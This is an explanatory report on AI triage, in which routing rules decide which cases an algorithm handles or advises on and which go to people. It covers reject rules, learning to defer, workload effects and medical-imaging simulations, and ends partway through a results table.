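# AI triage in decision-making: advising or automating only some cases

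## Four ways to divide decisions between people and an algorithm

In AI triage, an organisation lets an algorithm decide or advise on some cases and leaves the rest to people. A case can be a scan to read, a claim to pay, a letter to route or a defendant to release. The algorithm takes in the facts of a case and returns an answer or a score. It can be anything from a short scoring formula to a large neural network.

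Arguments about automation usually compare how many mistakes people and an algorithm make across the whole task. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, objected that this comparison ignores the choice of which cases to hand over. In their data on diabetic eye disease, the algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, but its error rate on a small set of others was far above its average. An organisation that knows how errors vary between cases can choose from four designs, instead of only choosing between people and the algorithm for the whole task.

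In the people-alone design, people decide every case without seeing any output from an algorithm. For example, an officer at a manual passport desk checks each traveller.

Under full advice, people decide every case and see the algorithm's recommendation each time. For example, some American courts use a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment for people awaiting trial. According to MDRC's *Effects of New Jersey's Criminal Justice Reform*, the judge gets a report on each person who comes before the court, with a recommendation to detain, release or supervise. The judge weighs it along with other factors, and the website Advancing Pretrial stresses that the judge always makes the final decision.

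Under full automation, the algorithm decides every case, as email spam filters do. According to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, Gmail's filter blocks nearly 10 million spam messages a minute before they reach an inbox, which is too many for people to review individually.

Triage is the fourth design. A routing rule, usually a threshold on a score, sends some cases to the algorithm and leaves the others to people. In the framework of Raghu and colleagues, a planner picks which cases go to the algorithm. People alone and full automation are the special cases in which the planner picks none or all of them.

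### Selective automation and selective advice

Triage comes in two forms, which differ in what the algorithm does with the cases it gets.

In selective automation, the algorithm decides some cases by itself and people decide the rest. The United States Postal Service (USPS) has sorted mail this way for decades. Its machines read the address on about 99% of the mail they process, according to USPS's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024). Images of the addresses they cannot read, about 2.3 million a day, go to a centre in Salt Lake City, where more than 730 employees work out where each item should go. In the 1990s the machines could read fewer than half of the addresses, and at the peak USPS needed 55 such centres.

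In selective advice, people decide every case but see the algorithm's recommendation on only some of them. A car's lane departure warning is an everyday example. A camera tracks the lane markings, and the driver sees or hears an alert only when the car drifts across them. According to *Driver Assistance Technologies*, a guide from the American road safety agency NHTSA, the system takes no action itself, so the driver has to steer back.

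In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), a person first estimates how likely a defendant is to break the terms of release. A second model then predicts whether the algorithm's estimate would improve on the person's, and the person sees the algorithm's estimate only if so. Withholding advice can help because advice sometimes makes a good prediction worse. Noti and Chen looked at data from an earlier experiment in which everyone saw the algorithm's estimate after making a first guess. The first guess was at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 66% of predictions. It was strictly better in 36%, and in about a third of those the person's prediction got worse after they saw the algorithm's.

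Selective automation lets some decisions go out without a person looking at them, while selective advice does not. The two forms can be combined. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) study policies that automate some cases and pass the others to people, either with or without the algorithm's assessment.

### The hospital sense of the word

In an emergency department, triage means deciding the order in which patients get care, with the most urgent first. Radiology software uses the word in the same sense. FDA's *Product Classification*, a database of the American medical device regulator, defines triage software as a product that prioritises time-sensitive images and notifies clinicians about them. The federal regulation on these products, which FindLaw reproduces, states that the device "does not remove cases from a reading queue." The software moves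 a scan with a suspected emergency to the top of the list, and a radiologist still reads every scan below it. When a commenter asked the FDA about software that suggests an order for a radiologist's worklist, the agency answered in the Federal Register (2020) that this was likely a triage device.

So a product labeled "triage" may be queue software, which only changes when a person looks at a case. It doesn't divide decisions as AI triage does, by changing whether a person decides the case or whether that person gets advice. The distinction blurs a little, because a radiologist who sees a scan moved to the top of the queue learns that the software flagged it as suspicious. This is a weak form of selective advice, though the regulation bars the software from marking a location on the image.

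### Coverage and accuracy

Coverage is the share of all cases on which the algorithm decides or advises. The postal percentages are coverage figures, and they vary with the kind of mail. USPS's *Postal Facts* reports that machines read nearly 98% of hand-addressed letters and 99.5% of machine-printed mail. Misread addresses instead lower accuracy on covered cases, which is how often the algorithm is right on the cases it takes.

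An algorithm abstains when it gives no output on a case and leaves it to a person, which researchers also call deferral. In most of their work the trigger is low confidence, but there can be other triggers. At the British border, electronic gates use face recognition to check passports. In *Border Force letter about eGates*, Steve Dann, chief operating officer of the UK's Border Force, calls gates and manual desks two methods of conducting the same process. Most travellers pass the gate, and an officer sees the others. The official guidance, *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)*, lists reasons for this that include a damaged chip and a face that no longer matches the photograph. It also lists the need to establish how a child is related to the adults travelling with them, a reason that would remain however confident the algorithm became.

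The technical literature writes these ideas down compactly. In the notation of *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026), let s(x) equal 1 if the algorithm takes case x and 0 if it abstains. Then

coverage = P[s(X) = 1]

selective risk = E[loss | s(X) = 1]

If every error counts as a loss of 1 and every correct answer as a loss of 0, accuracy on covered cases is 1 minus the selective risk. As *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) explains, selective risk gives the chance of a silent error for a patient whose case the algorithm has accepted. Because it is conditional on acceptance, it excludes every case on which the algorithm abstains and does not measure what happens to those patients.

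System accuracy is the share of all cases in which the final decision is right, whether a person or the algorithm made it. Under selective automation, it is the average of the algorithm's accuracy on the cases it decides and people's accuracy on the rest, weighted by the share of cases each decides.

system accuracy = coverage × accuracy on covered cases + (1 − coverage) × people's accuracy on the rest

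*Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) notes that when an algorithm rejects more cases, both its selective risk (its average error on the cases it accepts) and its coverage (the share of cases it accepts) can fall. But if people handle the rejected cases worse than the algorithm would have, the whole system becomes less accurate even as the algorithm's own record improves.

Most routing rules rely on a score, and it helps a great deal if the score is calibrated, meaning that it matches observed frequency. For example, 80% of cases scored 0.8 turn out positive. A calibrated score also shows how likely the algorithm is to be wrong. If the answer is "yes" for scores above 0.5 and "no" for scores below it, the answer for a case with score x is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. A score of 0.1 is therefore as useful as one of 0.9, while a score of 0.5 is no better than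 a coin toss. A calibrated score can still be uninformative. In the court records that Noti and Chen used, 29.8% of released defendants broke the terms of their release. An algorithm that scored every defendant 0.298 would be perfectly calibrated on those records but could not distinguish one defendant from another.

Automation bias means following an algorithm's output when it is wrong. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) worry about it in hospitals, where a wrong suggestion can become a wrong diagnosis. Under-response is the opposite error, giving an algorithm's output less weight than its accuracy warrants, and the same person can make both errors on different cases. Agarwal and colleagues test for under-response by checking whether people who see a calibrated score are right less often than they would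 have been by just following it.

### An invented example of 1,000 cases

The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. An office has 1,000 cases to decide, of which 700 are easy and 300 are hard. The algorithm gets 98% of the easy cases right, and people get 93%. On the hard cases, the algorithm gets 70% right and people get 80%.

People alone correctly decide 651 of the 700 easy cases and 240 of the 300 hard ones, for an accuracy of 89.1%. Full automation gets 686 and 210 right, or 89.6%. These averages are nearly equal, but the algorithm is more accurate on easy cases and people are more accurate on hard ones. If the algorithm decides the easy cases and people decide the hard ones, they get 686 and 240 right. System accuracy is then 92.6%, with 35 fewer errors than people make alone.

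Moving the coverage away from 70% in either direction costs accuracy.

| Coverage | Cases the algorithm decides | Accuracy on covered cases | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (people alone) | none | – | 89.1% |
| 50% | 500 easy | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 70% | 700 easy | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| 85% | 700 easy, 150 hard | 93.1% | 91.1% |
| 100% (full automation) | all | 89.6% | 89.6% |

Each easy case returned to people lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.05, so returning 200 lowers it by ten. Each hard case given to the algorithm lowers it by 0.1, so automating 150 lowers it by fifteen. The numbers behind the hump in the last column are made up, but *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in tests. The combined system beat both the model alone and the best human expert over a middle range of settings, and its performance moved back towards one or the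 other at the ends.

Accuracy on covered cases is a poor guide to the coverage that maximizes system accuracy. It is 98% at both 50% and 70% coverage, though the office makes ten more errors at 50%. Suppose instead that the algorithm's 14 errors on the 700 easy cases all fall among 500 of them. A vendor who restricts the algorithm to the other 200 can truthfully advertise 100% accuracy, but people then decide 800 cases and system accuracy falls from 92.6% to 90.5%.

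Suppose that, under full advice, people score 96% on easy cases and 78% on hard ones. They would make 672 plus 234 correct decisions, or 90.6%. That is better than they do unaided, but 20 fewer correct decisions than selective automation at 70% coverage. Under-response accounts for 14 of the 20, because people sometimes overruled the algorithm on easy cases, where following it would have given them 98%. The other six come from automation bias, because people followed enough wrong recommendations on hard cases to fall below the 80% they score unaided. Selective advice, which gives recommendations only on easy cases, would avoid those six errors and reach 91.2%. The ranking could change under other assumptions about advised people. If they always knew when to follow the algorithm, full advice would match or beat selective automation.

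The example also assumes that the office's routing rule separates easy cases from hard ones perfectly, which no real rule does. The gain comes entirely from this sorting. If the office picked 700 cases for the algorithm at random, system accuracy would be just under 89.5%, between that of people alone and full automation.

The most important assumption, and one that is easier to miss, is that people perform equally well whichever cases the algorithm takes. For example, people who score 80% on hard cases when these are mixed with easy ones are assumed to score 80% when they see only hard cases. Jabbour and colleagues observe that simulations of selective advice commonly build in this assumption, because they collect the decisions of people and the algorithm separately and combine them afterwards. Agarwal and colleagues similarly criticize earlier research on triage for leaving out how people's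 beliefs and effort change when their mix of cases does.

The error could run in either direction. People with 300 cases instead of 1,000 have more time for each, and Raghu and colleagues count this freed effort as one of the main benefits of triage. If the extra time raised accuracy on hard cases to 85%, the system's accuracy would reach 94.1%. But a day of only hard cases might also tire people. If their accuracy on these cases fell to about 73%, selective automation would do no better than full advice does in the example, and at 70% it would only match full automation. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) tests systems on a benchmark where human performance varies with workload, and the combination of people and algorithm still beats either alone at every intermediate level of coverage. Performance can also change for reasons other than workload. When Jabbour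 and colleagues told clinicians that the algorithm was abstaining, the clinicians were more likely to leave a condition untreated when it needed treatment than they were with no algorithm.

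## The theory of choosing which cases the algorithm handles

A real organisation, unlike the office in the 1,000-case example, has to route cases by estimating who is likely to be wrong. The oldest rules use only the algorithm's chance of error. Later rules add the person's chance of error and the limits on people's time, and work from 2026 adds changes in people's accuracy over a shift.

### Chow's reject rule

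C. K. Chow, who had earlier worked on machines that recognise characters, set out the classic rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs a fixed amount d. The algorithm abstains when its expected error on a case exceeds d. If it always answers with the most likely label, and that label has probability p, the rule is

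abstain if 1 − p > d

If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and the algorithm's answer is right with probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p. Abstaining has a fixed loss of d, so choosing the option with the smaller expected loss on each case minimizes the expected total. For a yes-or-no question with a calibrated score and d = 0.1, the algorithm answers when the score is at most 0.1 or at least 0.9, and abstains in between. If d is 0.5 or more, it never abstains, because the more likely answer is wrong at most half the time.

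Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated, without knowing the right answers, from the share of cases on which the algorithm abstains at each threshold. For a case exactly on the threshold, the algorithm's answer has a probability d of being wrong. So if lowering d from 0.10 to 0.08 makes the algorithm abstain on another 5% of cases, it avoids errors on between 0.4% and 0.5% of all cases.

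All of this depends on correct probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each label. For example, an algorithm that is overconfident when it answers "yes" needs a stricter threshold for "yes" than for "no". Someone also has to set a penalty for abstaining. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* covers versions of the problem that set a target for risk or coverage instead.

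### The risk-coverage curve

Each threshold gives one coverage and one selective risk, and plotting these pairs for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) asked which points on the curve a learner can reach from a limited set of training examples. At one end of the curve the algorithm answers every case, and at the other it answers as many as it can without making an error. An office that can tolerate errors in 2% of the cases the algorithm answers would look for the highest coverage at that risk.

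Their proofs assume that the task is noise-free, meaning some candidate rule gets every case right. The learner keeps every candidate rule that fits all the training examples, and answers a new case only if those rules all agree. Since the true rule is one of them, a unanimous answer must be correct. If the number of candidates is finite, the share of cases left unanswered shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. No other strategy that guarantees zero error can answer more cases, so the best way to select cases here is this test for unanimity rather than the usual threshold on a confidence score.

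The guarantee can fail when there are infinitely many candidates. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved this for linear classifiers, which separate two labels with a straight line or a plane. For some distributions of cases, any learner that guarantees zero error must reject every case. Most decisions in this report are also noisy. Two defendants with identical records can behave differently after release, so no rule based on those records is always right. An office usually has to accept some errors if the algorithm is to handle a useful share of cases.

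### Why confidence alone is the wrong criterion

Chow's rule charges the same cost, d, for every rejected case, so it ignores who handles the case and how well. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) point out in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* that most research on algorithms that can abstain also uses a constant cost and includes no human experts who then make a prediction. This is a problem because people handle some cases better than others. For example, a radiologist and an algorithm may both misread a blurred scan, and handing it over then uses the radiologist's time for little gain.

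Consider five invented cases.

| Case | Algorithm's chance of error | Person's chance of error | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 38% | 2 |
| B | 30% | 10% | 20 |
| C | 20% | 5% | 15 |
| D | 10% | 20% | −10 |
| E | 5% | 4% | 1 |

Chow's rule with d = 0.25 sends cases A and B to people, since the algorithm is least confident on those two. The expected number of errors over the five cases is then 0.83. Sending B and C instead takes the same amount of people's time and lowers the expected number of errors to 0.70, because people do hardly better than the algorithm on A, even though it is the algorithm's worst case.

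The comparative rule sends a case to the algorithm when the algorithm's expected loss on that case is lower than the person's. Here only case D goes to the algorithm, and the expected number of errors falls to 0.67, compared with 0.77 for people alone and 1.05 for full automation. Unlike Chow's rule, this one requires an estimate of how likely the person is to be wrong on each case.

### Learning to defer

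Madras, Pitassi and Zemel turned the comparison into a training problem in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), under the name learning to defer. The system learns to answer cases and to choose which ones to pass to a person, using past cases that record the person's answers. In the notation of Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, training aims to minimise

L(h, r) = E[(1 − r(x)) · 1[h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) · 1[m ≠ y]]

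Here x stands for the facts of a case and y for the right answer. The algorithm's answer is h(x) and the person's is m. The routing rule r(x) is 0 if the algorithm decides and 1 if the case goes to the person. The expression 1[...] is 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all cases. Only one of the two terms counts for each case, so L is 1 minus system accuracy.

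The routing rule that minimises L passes a case to the person when

P(m = y | x) ≥ the largest P(y = k | x) over all labels k

The left side is the person's chance of being right on a case with these facts, and the right side is the chance that the most likely label is correct. This is Chow's rule with the fixed penalty d replaced by the person's chance of error on the case. Mou and colleagues note that an expert may have knowledge the algorithm lacks, such as how a patient looked in the consulting room. An expert can therefore beat even the best possible algorithm that uses only x.

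L is hard to minimise directly. Training adjusts an algorithm in small steps that reduce its loss, but a small step rarely changes whether an answer is right, so most steps leave L unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replaced L with a smooth substitute that treats "defer" as an extra label. An algorithm that sorts images into ten categories then produces eleven scores. On each training case, the substitute loss falls as the score for the right category rises. If the person got that case right, the loss also falls as the score for "defer" rises. The algorithm chooses the category with the highest score, or hands the case to the person if "defer" scores highest.

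Mozannar and Sontag proved that their substitute is consistent, meaning that whatever minimises it also minimises L. This guarantee applies only at the minimum, which a real system with limited data may not reach. Consistency also does not make the scores calibrated. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues worked out what the scores converge to when several experts are available. If two categories have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and one expert is right 90% of the time, the scores come out at about 0.32, 0.21 and 0.47, because they must add up to 1. The order is correct, but 0.47 is far below the expert's accuracy. Adding an equally accurate second expert lowers each expert's score to 0.32, although both are still right 90% of the time.

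Montreuil and colleagues proved that estimating the categories and each expert's accuracy separately recovers the true probabilities at the minimum of the loss. Their version outperformed Mozannar and Sontag's in all 36 matched comparisons on a set of clothing images. Recovering the true probabilities matters to an organisation that wants to read the deferral score as a probability, for example to decide how much reviewing to pay for.

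### A cap on the cases people can take

The comparative rule gave people four of the five invented cases, including E, where they are better by a single point. Few organisations have that much staff time. Okati and colleagues add a cap b, the largest share of cases that people can take, and ask for the routing rule with the lowest average loss. They proved that, for any given algorithm, the best rule is a threshold on the difference in expected loss:

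send case x to a person if E[algorithm's loss − person's loss | x] > t

The threshold t depends on the cap. If people have time to spare, t is 0 and this is the comparative rule. With a cap of 40%, people can take two of the five cases, and any t from 2 up to just under 15 points selects B and C. Each slot of human time should go where it removes the most expected loss, and replacing B or C with any other case would remove less.

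The person's loss in this rule has to be calculated from individual experts' answers. Okati and colleagues proved that using the average answer instead biases the result when experts disagree. Suppose the right answer is 5 and two experts say 0 and 10. Their average is correct, but whichever expert gets the case will be off by 5.

Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, extend the result to any number of people and algorithms, each with a fixed share of the work. They proved that the best policy subtracts a price from each one's expected accuracy on a case and picks the highest result. The price is high for anyone in great demand. They also derived how much this sorting gains over random assignment with the same shares. With two decision-makers, and shares that let each take all the cases on which it is better, the gain is

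(1 − α) · p₁ · g₁ + α · p₂ · g₂

Here α is the first decision-maker's share of the work, p₁ is the share of cases on which it is better, and g₁ is its average lead on those cases. p₂ and g₂ are the same quantities for the other decision-maker. The figures from the 1,000-case example give a gap of 3.15 percentage points between perfect sorting and random assignment.

Choosing who handles which cases can help even when one side is better at all of them. If an algorithm beats doctors on every case but a hospital's policy reserves 10% of cases for doctors, they should get the ones where they trail the algorithm by the least. In their proofs about the best policy, Wu and colleagues assume that everyone's accuracy on each kind of case is known.

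### Training an algorithm for the cases it keeps

Okati and colleagues also proved that an algorithm trained to decide every case is generally not the best one for triage. Training for full automation balances errors across all cases. If people will decide some of them, the algorithm can give up accuracy on those cases to gain accuracy on the rest.

An imaginary insurer has ten repair claims, eight that will cost £1,000 and two that will cost £2,000. Its model gives every claim the same estimate, though anyone can see from the file which two are large. If costs are counted in hundreds of pounds and loss is the squared error, the best single estimate is 12. People can take two claims, and their estimates are off by 3, so their squared error is 9 on each. The threshold rule gives them the two large claims, where the model's squared error is 64, compared with 4 on each small claim.

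| Training | Model's estimate | Total squared error if the model decides all ten | Total squared error if people take the two large claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| On all ten claims | 12 | 160 | 50 |
| On the eight small claims | 10 | 200 | 18 |

The model in the second row performs worse when it handles all ten claims, yet in triage it cuts the total loss by almost two thirds. An organisation that picks the model with the best overall accuracy and then adds a routing rule would therefore choose the wrong one. This benefit arises only when the model is too limited to give the best possible answer on every case, so that improving its answers on some cases makes others worse.

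The model and the routing rule depend on each other, so Okati and colleagues train them in turns. They fit the model to the cases it currently keeps, recompute which cases it should keep, and repeat. Under mild conditions, each round provably lowers the loss. For a new case, nobody yet knows the right answer or what the person would say, so the system needs another model to predict where the case should go. The threshold theorem assumes the true expected losses are known, and errors in that prediction reduce the gain.

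### Fatigue, queues and drift

The results so far treat a person's accuracy on a given kind of case as fixed. But Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A drop of that size can change whether the person or the algorithm should handle a case.

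*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* models a person's accuracy as depending on how many cases they have already taken. Accuracy rises during a warm-up, then falls along an S-shaped curve to a floor. In one setting, simulated people start at 70–90% accuracy, peak at 80–100% and can fall to 40–50%. Only cases sent to the person add to their fatigue. Because each referral leaves the person more tired for later cases, comparing the person's and the algorithm's error rates on the current case isn't enough to decide who should handle it. The system instead learns which cases to refer by trial and error over sequences of 100 or 200 cases, keeping the person's workload within a set range.

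No theorem supports this method, and the evidence comes from simulated people. Averaged over all coverage levels, its accuracy on a set of everyday photographs was 74.0%, against 71.0% for the best competing method. On slides of colon tissue the lead was smaller, 84.1% against 83.2%. One test took its fatigue curve from real mammogram readers, but the readers' answers were still simulated. The chance of a simulated error also depends only on workload, so the simulated people find no kind of image harder than another. When the simulated person hardly tired, mixing people and the algorithm no longer beat using one of them alone, so the advantage of triage on this benchmark depends heavily on the fatigue built into it.

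Mou and colleagues assume that a person's accuracy can change over time, whatever the cause. Their best rule is the comparative rule, using the person's current chance of being right instead of a fixed one, which follows directly from the loss function. The hard part is estimating that chance. Their system learns from past data how accuracy usually changes during a session, then updates that estimate with the person's recent record. In simulations that copied the accuracy curves of three real image annotators, it raised system accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points over a system that ignored time.

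They also replayed the annotators' real answers, 200 from each, and found gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, the last too small to distinguish from chance. This is the closest any of these three models comes to a test on real people. The gains on chest X-rays were also clear, but the expert was simulated and Mou and colleagues had deliberately exaggerated the drift. Most of the benefit came from the learned pattern. Removing all feedback on the person's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points in the annotator simulations. Feedback mattered more when the person departed from the usual pattern, but the system gets data on a person's errors only from the cases it sends them, so if it stops sending cases to a tired expert, it cannot detect when the expert recovers.

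Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a different limit, the queue for experts' time. A language model either answers each question or refers it to a queue for expert review. The best policy compares the expected loss from a wrong answer with the loss from one more referral, which includes the extra waiting it causes for later questions. Suppose an error has a loss of 1 and a review has a loss of 0.25. If a short queue adds 0.15 for waiting, the system should refer any answer with less than a 60% chance of being right. If a long queue adds 0.45, the cut-off drops to 30%. This is Chow's rule again, but with a d that rises as the queue grows.

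The system also has to learn how often the language model is right at each level of confidence, but it gets feedback only on the questions it refers for review. If a few early results make the model seem more accurate than it is, the system stops referring similar questions and never corrects its estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautiously low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews come back. They proved that, in the worst case, the extra loss from having to learn grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, and that no method can do much better.

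Their experiments simulate the queue but use real answers from language models. On a set of medical exam questions, when the larger of two models gave the same answer 20 times out of 20, it was right only 79% of the time. A policy that treated this agreement as a calibrated score had 20 to 65 times the excess cost of the best learning method. Both the proofs and the experiments assume that experts are always right, so they don't cover cases that people also find hard.

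### When advice overlaps with what the person knows

Under all these rules, either the person or the algorithm makes the whole decision. When the algorithm only advises, its value depends on how much its recommendation adds to what the person knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an algorithm each detect 70% of real cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. A positive from either one means only a 6.5% chance of disease. If they rely on separate evidence, a positive from both means an 83.1% chance, so an algorithm that would hardly ever justify treatment by itself can be very useful as advice.

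The benefit shrinks if both rely on the same blood test, and advice can even do harm if the doctor takes the algorithm's agreement as independent confirmation. This mistake is called correlation neglect. To study it, Amin and colleagues imagine a pool of equally informative clues about an unknown quantity. The person has some of the clues and the algorithm has some. The overlap λ is the share of the algorithm's clues that the person already has. Three precisions describe how much each source of information is worth: τ₀ for what was known beforehand, τ_H for the person's clues and τ_A for the algorithm's. A higher precision means a smaller error. The average squared errors are

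person alone = 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)

algorithm alone = 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)

advised person = 1 / T + 2λτ_A / T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The last term is the penalty for overlap. If λ is below one half, advice from any algorithm helps, however weak. Above one half, advice helps only if τ_A exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1), and a weaker algorithm makes the person's decisions worse. The table applies the formulas with τ₀ and τ_H both equal to 1 and an overlap of two thirds.

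| Algorithm's precision | Person alone | Algorithm alone | Advised person | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | Person alone |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | Advised person |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | Algorithm alone |

Advice is the best option only in a middle range of precision, which in this example runs from about 0.67 to 1.11. More overlap narrows the range, and here it disappears when λ reaches 0.75. Beyond that point, whichever of the two is more accurate should decide alone.

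Amin and colleagues conclude that automating decisions will eventually work better than advising people if algorithms keep improving and people's use of them does not. This conclusion depends on correlation neglect, which is people's failure to account for the overlap between the algorithm's information and their own. They also prove that a person who accounted for the overlap correctly would never do worse for seeing the advice, and would always do at least as well as the algorithm alone. Training people to do this, or showing them which parts of a recommendation are new to them, would therefore extend the range of cases in which advice is worth giving.

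These results are all mathematical, and the exact thresholds depend on assuming bell-shaped errors and a squared loss. The model also treats overlap as a property of a whole field, such as radiology, and is not used to choose between cases. If overlap varies from case to case, the same logic would favour showing recommendations only where the algorithm has evidence that the person lacks. That would require measuring overlap in real tasks, which Amin and colleagues leave to future work.

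## Simulations on past cases

The routing rules in the last section need estimates of how often people and the algorithm are wrong on each kind of case. The easiest way to get them is from closed cases. A researcher takes an archive that holds a person's decision, an algorithm's output and the right answer for every case, applies a routing rule, and counts the errors that would have resulted. For example, if the rule assigns a scan to the algorithm, the researcher uses the algorithm's answer, and otherwise the radiologist's recorded one. Researchers can test every level of coverage on the same archive without risk to any patient. Careful researchers set the rule on one part of the archive and test it on another, because a rule looks better than it is on the cases used to set it.

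### Diabetic eye disease

Raghu and colleagues ran an early simulation of this kind on photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors grade these images from 1 to 5 for damage caused by diabetes, and a grade of 3 or more means the patient needs referral to a specialist. Several doctors had graded each test image separately. A group of doctors had then discussed the image and agreed on one grade, which served as the right answer. For each image, a neural network estimated the probability that the patient needed referral. The researchers set its cut-off so that it referred as many patients as the doctors did.

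They wrote the planner's problem as

minimise Σ g(x) over the cases in S + Σ f(x, kₓ) over the cases in T

subject to Σ kₓ ≤ B

The algorithm decides the cases in S, with loss g(x), and people decide those in T, with loss f(x, k), where k is the human effort spent on the case. The total effort available is B, and one unit of effort here is one doctor's grade. Unlike Okati and colleagues' cap on the number of cases people can take, B limits their total effort, so a planner can give three doctors to a hard image and none to an easy one.

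To make the problem manageable, Raghu and colleagues gave every image in T the same number of grades. If the algorithm takes a share α of the images and there are c grades per image overall, each remaining image gets c / (1 − α). They then ranked the images by a triage score,

τ(x) = f(x, c / (1 − α)) − g(x)

and gave the algorithm those with the highest scores. This is the comparative rule with human effort written into it.

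To predict the two losses for a new image, the researchers trained two small networks. One predicts whether the diagnostic network will disagree with the doctors' grades, and the other predicts whether the doctors will disagree with each other. To train the second, they split each image's grades into two halves and compared them. Disagreement is an imperfect measure of human error, because doctors can all give the same wrong grade.

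Doctors were wrong on about 5.5% of images and the algorithm on about 4%, but doctors had the lower chance of error on about 5% of the images. Triage brought errors down to about 3.5%. That figure is slightly optimistic, because it is the best result the researchers got from trying different levels of coverage on the test images themselves.

Triage using a simpler score also beat both doctors and full automation, though by less. The score is m(x)(1 − m(x)), where m(x) is the algorithm's probability of referral, and it peaks at m(x) = 0.5. Ranking the images by the true difference in error rates, which requires knowing the correct answers, cut errors much further. Raghu and colleagues concluded that better predictions of who will be wrong might now be more useful than a better diagnostic algorithm.

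### Better matching and freed time

The drop to 3.5% combines two gains. Each image goes to the AI or the doctors, whichever is more likely to read it correctly, and automating some images frees the doctors to spend more time on the others. With a budget of one doctor's grade per image, automating half the images leaves two grades for each of the rest, which the simulation averaged to reach a decision.

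The invented office with 1,000 cases can be used to separate the gains due to matching and to freed time. When the algorithm takes the 700 easy cases and one person decides each hard case, system accuracy rises from 89.1% to 92.6%, a gain of 3.5 points that comes entirely from matching. But the office has time for 1,000 human decisions and has used only 300. Suppose three people judge each hard case and the majority decides. If each person is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. System accuracy then reaches 95.5%, and the additional 2.9 points come from freed time.

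It is optimistic to assume that people's errors are independent, since people often misjudge the same blurred image. The second gain also disappears if the office automates to employ fewer people, and some of that gain may be possible without automation. The human baseline in the study gave every image the same number of grades. With two or three grades available per image, an algorithm that only predicted which images were hard could assign the extra grades to those images and leave every decision to doctors.

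### When the algorithm's errors count as worse

A hospital might consider a mistake by an algorithm worse than the same mistake by a doctor, for instance because it is harder to spot and correct. Raghu and colleagues allow for this with a weight λ on the algorithm's losses:

minimise λ Σ g(x) + Σ f(x, kₓ)

With λ = 10, full automation's 40 errors per 1,000 images count as 400, against 55 for doctors. These totals favor having doctors read every image. But when the researchers ranked images by the algorithm's own uncertainty, it made no errors on the safest 35%, or on the safest 44% with the auxiliary networks. Automating those images looks right however large λ is, because there are no errors to multiply.

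Even if a sample contains no errors, a standard rule of thumb says that the true error rate could plausibly be as high as three divided by the sample size. Another batch of the same size might therefore contain three errors, which would count as 30 at λ = 10, more than half of the doctors' total on all 1,000 images. The rule also assumes that the cut-off was fixed in advance, but the 35% and 44% figures depend on where the first error fell in these same images.

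A second set of images shows how much a few errors can change such figures. These images had no agreed grades, so the grades from half of each image's doctors were treated as correct, and those from the other half represented the human decisions in the system. Triage again beat both alternatives. But in one of three training runs, two misread images appeared about a tenth of the way down the ranking, which cut the error-free share from 24% to 10%. The auxiliary networks also did no better than plain uncertainty.

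### CoDoC and its successors

The 2019 algorithm and its error rates are now out of date, but the method has held up better. Raghu and colleagues' auxiliary networks need access to the internal workings of the diagnostic network, which a hospital that buys a sealed commercial product does not have. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) describes a system called CoDoC that does not need this access. CoDoC learns from past cases, using the algorithm's score, the clinician's opinion and whether the patient had the disease.

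CoDoC uses these to estimate how the clinicians' accuracy compares with the algorithm's at every score, and defers to the clinicians wherever they do better, often in a middle range of scores. A weight sets how much a missed disease matters relative to a false alarm. The estimates are smoothed curves rather than raw counts, because an archive may hold very few patients with the disease at a given score. Compared with a plain search for the best thresholds, smoothing made almost no difference on large archives but did better on a small one.

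The table gives three of the results. Sensitivity is the share of real cases found, and each cell shows sensitivity first and specificity second.

| Past cases | People alone | Algorithm alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, UK, two readers | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 68.3%, 96.9% |
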